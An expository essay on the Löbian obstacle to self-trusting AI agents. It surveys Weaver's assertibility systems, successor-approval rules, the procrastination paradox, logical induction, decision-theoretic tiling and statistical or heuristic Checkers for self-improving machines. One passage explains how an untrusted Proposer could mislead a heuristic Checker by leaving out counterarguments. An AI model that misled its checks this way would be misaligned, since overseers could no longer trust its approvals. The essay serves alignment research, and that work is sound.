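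A bet pays 1 if T is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the fallback is worth 0.50. Let β be the target theorem for taking the bet. T can prove "β, or β is provable in T" by cases. If T is consistent, the bet pays 1 and β is true. If T is inconsistent, T proves everything, including β.

Either half of this sentence would permit the bet if T proved it. But if T is sound, it proves neither. It cannot prove β, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. It cannot prove □β either, because then, by soundness, β would have a proof. So the machine turns down a bet that it has, in a sense, shown to be good. The result is the same if proofs of □□β, □□□β and so on also permit the bet.

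The simple rule does not cover another form of the same bet. Weaver showed that T can prove that, for every number n, the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove that no number codes such a proof. The simple rule would accept a proof that this general statement is provable, whereas the machine only has a proof that each instance is provable, which is weaker.

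Weaver rejects ignoring the word "provable" wherever it occurs in a theorem, because this turns truths into falsehoods. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", and dropping "PA proves" from that theorem turns it into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". Adding a truth predicate to T would let the machine argue that β is true in both cases, but only for proofs in T. A machine that used the enlarged theory would be unable to trust proofs in that theory.

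### How many layers of "provable"?

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected even to the simple rule. Suppose the assistant displays φ when it has a proof of φ, or a proof that φ is provable, or a proof that it is provable that φ is provable, and so on. When the reservoir program sees φ on the display, it can prove that some number of layers of provability is correct, but not which number. It therefore cannot act on the report, even though the two programs reason in exactly the same way.

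A display that shows the number of layers solves this. If the assistant relied on another machine that displayed φ with the number 1,584, the assistant must display φ with at least 1,585. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* defends this requirement by arguing that a chain of trust has to end somewhere. Anyone who follows the reports back through 1,585 machines finds one that proved φ. Without the numbers, the reports could form an endless chain like that of the thesis advisors. All the machines can use PA, because the number decreases along the chain instead of the strength of the theory.

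Trying to cover every number of layers with one sentence fails. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "φ, or ψ is provable". T then proves □ψ → ψ, so by Löb's theorem it proves ψ. This holds for any φ, so a Checker that accepted ψ in place of φ would permit every action.

### Assertibility

Weaver's fuller proposal uses assertibility, which is broader than provability in a particular theory. Weaver (2015), in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, calls a sentence assertible if one can affirm it on logically conclusive grounds. For example, it is assertible that there are infinitely many primes. Someone who knows that all of PA's theorems are assertible also knows that 0 = 1 is not among them, so for that person the consistency of PA is assertible too, even though PA does not prove it.

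This may sound too vague for a machine to use. Weaver's reply is to give axioms for it. Let T be a theory of arithmetic that includes PA, and let T⁺ be T with a new symbol A, where Aφ means that φ is assertible. The axioms of T⁺ about A are, in words:

- "φ or χ" is assertible exactly when φ is assertible or χ is.
- "φ and χ" is assertible exactly when both are.
- If φ(n) is assertible for some number n, then "there is an n such that φ(n)" is assertible.
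- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when every instance is.
- If "φ implies χ" is assertible, and φ is, then χ is.
- **Capture:** if φ, then φ is assertible.
- **Jump:** all the axioms of T⁺ apart from this one are assertible.

Weaver reads the "if φ" in Capture constructively, as "given a proof of φ", and requires that one can always recognise a proof as a proof. Capture would be implausible if "if φ" meant "if φ is true". Because of this constructive reading, he uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain A, in which one cannot assume "φ or not φ" without grounds for one or the other.

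The list has no axiom that leads from Aφ back to φ. Weaver calls this missing principle release. Adding it would make T⁺ inconsistent, as we can see from a sentence L that means "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So T⁺ proves that L is false. With release, L would be true if it were assertible, so T⁺ would also prove that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so T⁺ would prove a contradiction.

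Without release, T⁺ can prove a single sentence stating that every theorem of T⁺ is assertible. The jump axiom covers the other axioms, capture covers the jump axiom, and the rules for "implies" and "for every" carry assertibility from each line of a proof to the next. For each φ, this gives

□φ → Aφ,

where □ now means provability in T⁺. Löb's theorem does not apply, because Aφ stands where the reflection principle has φ.

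Weaver then changes the rule for acting: if φ permits an action, so does Aφ. He calls this the box rule. It deals with all the earlier cases:

- If the assistant has proved φ, then □φ, and so Aφ.
- If "φ, or φ is provable", then φ or Aφ. By capture, Aφ follows either way.
- If every instance of φ(n) is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is "for every n, φ(n)".

T⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible, so a machine that uses T⁺ can bet that T⁺ is consistent. The troublesome implication about PA stays harmless because the axioms do not allow us to infer that "φ implies χ" is assertible from "if φ is assertible, then χ is assertible".

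### Has the gap only changed its name?

The machine now acts on Aφ without having proved φ, so the box rule needs a justification. Weaver proves that if T is sound, T⁺ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for any finite number of layers. Designers who believe T is sound can therefore justify adopting the rule. Consistency is not enough here either. If T is PA plus "PA proves a contradiction", then T⁺ is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule permits any action.

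The machine itself cannot give this justification. The axioms are compatible with every sentence being assertible, and Weaver uses that interpretation to show that T⁺ is consistent whenever T is. T⁺ even refutes the sentence "0 = 1 is not assertible". T⁺ proves that the negation of L is assertible, so if L were assertible too, 0 = 1 would be assertible. The sentence "0 = 1 is not assertible" therefore implies that L is not assertible. But "L is not assertible" is L itself, which T⁺ has refuted.

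Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, proves the same result for a system that also has symbols for truth and meaningfulness. He calls it "not a happy conclusion", though not a contradiction. Read constructively, it means only that one cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. He gives this as the reason for leaving release out. The conviction that no conclusive argument can lead to a falsehood becomes circular, he argues, once people use it as a step in the arguments it is supposed to justify.

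A weaker form of release would let a machine that has proved Aφ write down φ as its next line. Weaver's other systems include this rule and are consistent. The Checker could then go back to requiring φ itself. But a proof that uses the rule k times shows only that its conclusion is assertible with k + 1 layers, so the machine again needs the value of k, which a report of the proof may not include.

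The gap between "provable" and "true" has become a gap between "assertible" and "true". The Checker's code acts on assertible statements as if they were true, without a theorem to justify doing so. This still helps a machine that only needs to use other machines' proofs. The machine can act on a report without rechecking the proof, and it can take some good bets that no proof in T would have permitted.

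### Successors that act

An assistant reports one theorem at a time, but a successor with its own Checker acts on theorems the parent has never seen, so the parent has to vouch for all of them beforehand. Weaver regards this as much harder. He first suggests avoiding it by letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, that could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

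The box rule lets a parent approve some successors that act. Suppose the successor uses T⁺ but departs from its fallback action only when it has a proof of its target theorem. For each observation, the theorem is assertible because it is either provable or, if the successor takes its fallback action, trivially true. The guarantee for all observations is then assertible, and so is the parent's own target theorem, which is all the parent needs to approve the successor.

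This successor's rule for acting is stricter than the parent's. If the successor may also act on Aφ, the parent gets its target theorem with two layers of "assertible" and can still install the successor by applying the box rule twice. But an exact copy of the parent may act on any number of layers, so the parent can prove only that some number is enough, as with the assistant that did not display one.

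Weaver's solution gives each agent its own number of layers. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the theory, without saying what numbers they are, and an axiom for each that it exceeds the next by one. The first agent, M₁, may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible with κ₁ layers. Its successor M₂ needs κ₂ layers, and so on. M₁ can then approve M₂:

1. M₂ acts only with a proof that its action makes the goal assertible with κ₂ layers. M₁ establishes this from M₂'s code.
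2. If M₁ switches M₂ on, M₂ will act in some way. M₁ has to prove this too.
3. Whatever the theory proves is assertible. So switching M₂ on makes the goal assertible with κ₂ + 1 layers.
4. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, M₁ may switch M₂ on.

Whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but any one proof mentions only finitely many of the constants, and large enough numbers satisfy the axioms for those. Adding the constants therefore introduces no contradiction. Weaver considers the agents' rules for acting effectively equivalent because every agent uses the same theory and no κ has a definite value. He calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

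The button example shows a more serious difficulty. Suppose the goal is for someone to press the button, but M₁ only switches on M₂, which only switches on M₃, and so on. The four lines apply to every agent in the series, so each has permission to pass the job on, and nobody presses the button. With ordinary numbers, such as 7, 6 and 5, the last agent would need a proof about the goal with no layers at all, so it would have to press. The κs have no last member, so no agent is forced to press. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* notes that a chain of advisors is safe if the first one really proves theorems and each later one trusts the one before. This does not help a parent, which has to trust the agents that come after it.

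### Accepting a successor that is no worse

Another way to loosen the rule is to require a comparison between parent and successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* applies this to a toy problem. A program X receives one of two questions, either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult an oracle that determines whether a sentence has a proof in PA.

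A program that says yes to chocolate and refuses every successor is a winner, but not a useful one. The same is true of a program that accepts only exact copies of itself. A more flexible winner accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner, but the Löbian obstacle makes it refuse its own copy.

The post borrows an idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and Löb's theorem can guarantee that two such programs cooperate. The analogous rule for successors is to accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts its copy, since the sentence is a tautology. Unfortunately it accepts every other program as well:

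1. By the definition of a winner, if X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. So PA proves "if X accepts Y, then (if X is a winner, then Y is a winner)".
2. Suppose "X accepts Y" has a proof. By line 1, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" has a proof too, which is X's condition for accepting Y.
3. PA can carry out line 2, so it proves "if it is provable that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y".
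4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X accepts Y.

Nothing here depends on what Y does. X accepts a program that says no to chocolate and so becomes a loser itself.

The repaired rule counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y. The derivation above fails at line 1, because if X accepts Y and cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps.

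X still accepts its own copy and any program that PA proves to be a winner. X says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose within two steps. Then no program it accepts can lose within two steps, and the argument repeats for every number of steps, so X is a winner.

One commenter took "steps" to mean steps of computation and suggested a program Y that runs X to the end and then says no. Y might seem to pass because it takes longer to fail than X takes to finish, but in the intended sense it fails in one step, so X rejects it. A correspondent named Wei proposed a rule that doesn't count steps. Under this rule, X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. This is close to Milawa's requirement for a conservative checker. At least one program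 passes the step-counting rule but not Wei's.

Under either rule, X never proves that it or its successor is a winner. People who believe that PA is sound make the final argument, as with the box rule. The step-counting works because a loser always loses within a finite number of steps, so it would not work for a goal like "someone presses the button at some time". The reservoir program would also need more than the toy does, since its target theorem compares values rather than yes-or-no answers.

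### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) changes what an agent can conclude about its own knowledge. It uses the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief, where "the agent knows φ" replaces □φ. The usual versions satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge. Most also have a rule that whatever the agent knows is true, which is a reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones.

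Ahrenbach's two logics drop the counterpart of internal necessitation, the principle that if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. In its place, one logic requires that the agent believe φ only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows φ. The other requires only that the agent's evidence not rule out that it knows φ. In both, whatever the agent knows is true and its beliefs are consistent.

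A proof-checking agent cannot choose to drop internal necessitation, because for PA and stronger theories it is a theorem about the ordinary meaning of "there is a proof". To lose it, the builders would have to use an unusual definition of provability or a theory too weak to prove that a successful check can itself be checked. The parent relies on this kind of reasoning when it verifies a Checker. Ahrenbach's new logics are for agents that resemble people, and he accepts that the logic of provability, which keeps Löb's theorem and gives up the rule that whatever is provable is true, suits an agent concerned with mathematics.

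Even for those agents, blocking Löb's theorem is not enough. Consider the sentence N, "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N, and this proves N. But Ahrenbach keeps necessitation, by which the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows N, which is a contradiction. Weaver uses the same argument against release. The argument works without internal necessitation or distribution, so an agent that can form the sentence N must give up either necessitation or the rule that its knowledge is always true.

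## Confidence in place of proof

Löb's theorem may never be an obstacle for an agent that needs only to be confident in its successor. Suppose the reservoir program can install its copy whenever its best estimate favours doing so. The program assigns a probability near 1 to ZFC being sound, and a probability of one in a million to the copy's Checker ever passing a false target theorem. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this risk lowers the copy's expected value by at most 0.000001. The copy is still worth at least 0.507999 and the fallback is worth 0.50, so the program installs the copy.

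### Estimating a successor's value

Two of the advisers who reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper for Open Philanthropy in 2016 doubted on these grounds that the obstacle matters for real AI. One thought it was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. The other expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but do not choose actions by proving theorems. The first reviewer thought there was room for legitimate disagreement, and that anyone who considered the question easy to settle had probably not engaged with the case for the research.

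That reviewer deferred to Paul Christiano, who sets out the objection in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. Imagine an agent A that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. A is deciding whether to create another agent, B. How much good B would do is one more quantity to estimate, so A will not predictably overrate or underrate B and will give B's existence the right weight.

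Christiano adds that people have no axiom that their own judgment is trustworthy. They trust it, as far as they do, because they have seen how reliable it is, much as they would trust a wise colleague. New evidence can override this kind of trust. If you learn both that you assign a claim a probability of 49% and that the claim is true, you start believing it.

Christiano argues that the series of rewrites need not be long, which weakens the case for requiring near certainty before it starts. Ten improvements of 30% each already multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold. Earlier versions can also monitor their successors. Christiano therefore sees little promise in techniques for "licensing" successors unless those techniques improve the agent's predictions.

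Soares, replying for MIRI, accepted much of this, including that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not run into analogous problems. He noted that humans more or less manage to trust themselves, but he wanted to know how such reasoning works. He argued that even an agent that relies on heuristics will do badly if they approximate a method that fails, and that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too. He attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different views on how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and on whether basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first.

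Christiano's argument works for the agent he describes, but such an agent is hard to specify because A has to estimate the results of computations it cannot run, including its own later reasoning. Christiano grants that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy. Several formal models are attempts to fill this gap.

### A probability that refers to itself

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's derivation uses distribution, the condition that lets proofs of φ → χ and φ combine into a proof of χ. This condition fails if "has a proof" is replaced with "has a probability of at least 0.99", because when φ → χ and φ each have a probability of 0.99, χ is only guaranteed a probability of 0.98.

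In the same year Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a reasoner that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for its own probabilities that obeys this principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

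if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. This uncertainty lets it avoid the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 0.5, and the reasoner cannot tell whether it is slightly lower.

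The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The principle above describes the reasoner from outside, and a limit reminiscent of Gödel's applies when a version of it is stated in the reasoner's own language. According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the reasoner can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but it cannot assign positive probability to their being coherent and also obeying that version of the principle. A parent considering a successor of the same design would want to believe both things about the successor's probabilities.

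The worse problem was the procrastination paradox, in which the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein wrote a short technical report on it in 2014, which MIRI lists as "Procrastination in probabilistic logic". According to Fallenstein and Soares's summary, the report found that the system is subject to the paradox "in almost the same form as proof-based systems".

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a related argument that is easier to follow. It uses an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent in a series can press the button or wait. Let Bᵢ be the claim "agent i or a later agent presses". Agent i must press if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1. Otherwise, it may press or wait.

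1. Suppose Bᵢ has a probability below 1. A press by a later agent would make Bᵢ true, so Bᵢ₊₁ also has a probability below 1.
2. Agent i must then press, which makes Bᵢ certain and contradicts line 1. So every Bᵢ has probability 1.
3. Since every Bᵢ₊₁ has probability 1, no agent has to press. The oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever does.

Every agent is certain that somebody will press the button, and they may all be wrong. This supports Soares's claim that self-reference can cause trouble without proofs, but it is weaker evidence against Christiano's argument. A person who had watched a thousand identical agents wait would not be certain that a later one would press the button, so these agents' estimates are worse than a person's. The example shows that an agent's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be poor estimates.

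### What logical induction proves

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) sets a requirement stronger than consistency. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them day by day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems in a theory such as PA. Its probability for a sentence φ works like the market price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The requirement is that no trader using an efficient strategy can exploit the market by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper constructs a program that meets this requirement by simulating an economy of traders.

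A logical inductor comes to trust the theory it works in. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. It learns to trust stronger theories in the same way, including ZFC if ZFC is consistent. But its probability for "PA is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, never approaches 1, because no theorem of PA rules out a contradiction altogether. The limited claim may be enough for an agent that will only ever see proofs of limited length.

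The inductor also learns to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, the self-trust theorem states that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The inductor's current probability for φ, given that it will later think φ more than 95% likely, is at least about 95%, even if φ looks improbable today. This is the nearest probabilistic counterpart of the reflection principle, "if φ has a proof, then φ". Later confidence in φ replaces the proof, and the conclusion is confidence in φ instead of φ itself.

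The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "more than p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. With the sharp condition, self-referential sentences would refute the statement. One such sentence is "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts this result with the corresponding property in deductive logic, and explains that the inductor can access its future beliefs only with limited precision.

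The theorem describes long-run behavior, so it gives the reservoir program no guarantee about today's approval. It applies to an infinite sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can generate efficiently. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as the days go by, but the theorem sets no date by which it must be small. Suppose φₙ is "the successor proposed on day n is at least as good as the fallback". The inductor could misjudge its later self badly on each of the first million days and still satisfy the theorem. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

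A logical inductor can come to trust its later self, but only in the long run, and a reservoir's owners may not survive its early mistakes. A proof-checking agent with a sound theory has the opposite problem. Even its first approval is safe, but it cannot approve a copy of itself.

### When an agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues define trust by the agent's choices. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance to modify that self, it does not prefer to. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. One version picks a complete policy at the start, with a response to every observation. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its behaviour, but the proof is too easy because the agent has already made all its decisions and never has to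 trust a later one it cannot foresee.

The main result concerns a version that picks one response at a time. Suppose the water is high, and the reservoir program could rewrite itself now so that it will open the second valve when the water is low. An assumption called Limited Self-Modification allows a rewrite to fix the response to only one other observation, and does not let it force further rewrites. The proof compares this rewrite with leaving the program alone:

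1. Fixing the response is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way now and opening the valve later by choice. This is **Fine-Grained Fairness**: the world does not reward or punish the rewriting itself.
2. That cannot be worth more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for low water.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if its later self takes "whichever low-water action belongs to the best pair", even though the agent may not know which action that is. This is **Faith in Joint Argmax**. (An argmax is the option with the highest value.)
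4. The agent is certain that this is also the action its later self will rate best when it considers low water alone. This is **Action Coordination**.
5. The agent is certain that it always takes the action it rates best, an assumption called **Knowledge of Decision Procedure**. So lines 3 and 4 describe what it will do anyway, and some ordinary action now is worth at least as much as the rewrite.

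Action Coordination rules out cases in which the two selves could settle on the wrong plan. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice and chooses again. It wins $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other self will probably choose red, it chooses red too, and it would gain from a rewrite that forced it to choose green.

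Faith in Joint Argmax does the work that the reflection principle did. Instead of going from "proved acceptable" to "acceptable", the agent goes from "my later self will take the action that calculation rates best" to "I will do as well as the best action would". In a simpler form, which Demski and colleagues use in an appendix, the assumption reads

E(u, given that I take whichever action I rate best) ≥ the highest value of E(u, given that I take a), over all actions a,

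where E(u, …) is the agent's present expected utility. Suppose the program expects 0.60 from opening the second valve at low water and less from anything else. It must then expect at least 0.60 from "whatever I rate best", without working out what that will be. If it worried about mistakes in its later calculation and expected only 0.58, it would prefer to fix the response now.

Löb's theorem does not rule this assumption out, because the agent's expectations only have to satisfy it, without the agent proving anything about them. But Demski and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong". They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations, which brings back the difficulties of 2013.

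The assumption also sets no upper limit on the agent's confidence in its later decisions, so an agent that overestimates them satisfies it easily. Such an agent would leave itself unmodified even when a rewrite would correct a fault. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent will choose not to modify itself, but the designers still have to establish that this choice would be good.

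### Letting the error shrink

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, covers the case where the agent's faith in its later choices is slightly misplaced. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, the error passes through the remaining steps without growing, so no rewrite looks more than ε better than leaving the program alone. In the example, with expectations of 0.60 and 0.58, ε is 0.02.

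The paper then has the agent face the same kind of decision repeatedly and learn from the rewards. Under further conditions, the average error approaches zero. One version requires the agent's beliefs about its two decisions to be independent in a certain sense. Another instead requires the agent to keep exploring by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though it can do so more and more rarely.

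For the reservoir program, the second version would include draining the basin repeatedly, forever. An average is also a poor guide to safety when one mistake can be irreversible. A single bad approval on day 400 has no effect on the long-run average, so this theorem, like the one about logical inductors, doesn't settle whether any particular approval is sound. The paper notes that an agent that makes only one decision cannot use the exploring method.

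### What a Checker would test

These agents have no separate Checker. Each evaluates its successor with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else, so the designers would have to trust all of those mechanisms. To keep the original division of labour, the designers would need a small program that judges arguments that fall short of proof.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe what such a program might be. Their heuristic estimator takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess even when the set is empty, whereas a proof verifier gives no verdict without a valid proof. By default, the estimator treats two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related. For example, a random number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives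 an estimate of about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, and so infinitely many in all.

A reservoir Checker of this kind would estimate EU(o, a) − EU(o, fallback(o)) and allow the action if the result was well above zero. It could approve the copy without a reflection principle, because an estimate of the copy's reliability would be enough. Its acceptance would mean only that the action looks better given the arguments so far. A later argument could reverse that estimate, which cannot happen to a conclusion with a valid proof in a sound theory.

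This gives an untrusted Proposer a new way to mislead the Checker. The same reasoning about primes gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, until someone points out that one of the two numbers is always even. A Proposer could submit the first argument and omit the second. A valid proof holds whatever the Proposer leaves out, but an estimate can be wrong because of a missing counterargument, so somebody has to look for one. If the Checker does this, it will no longer be small or simple. Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six of their basic requirements.

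Statistical tests are easier to build. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each update with a certificate that the update improves a specified score. The designers set a limit on the probability of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the score, and divide that probability among the tests. If the limit is 5%, the first test might have a 2.5% chance of error, the second 1.25%, and so on. The tenth would be allowed about 0.005%, so later updates need much stronger evidence and the machine will miss more real improvements.

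Here, if the tests are statistically valid, acceptance has a definite meaning from the first update onwards, but it concerns only the chosen score. Much as with the frozen checker, the guarantee comes from the designers' argument about a fixed testing procedure, so an update that replaced the procedure would need its own justification. Wu and colleagues' short demonstration shows that the method runs, but they do not offer it as evidence about error rates over a long series of updates.

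The 2025 coding agents named after the Gödel machine also do without proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes agents that rewrite their own code, score the new versions on programming benchmarks and keep an archive of promising ones to build on. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search with a measure defined over an agent's whole line of descendants. Since rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, a better score is some evidence that the next rewrite will be better too, but it doesn't limit what that rewrite may do.
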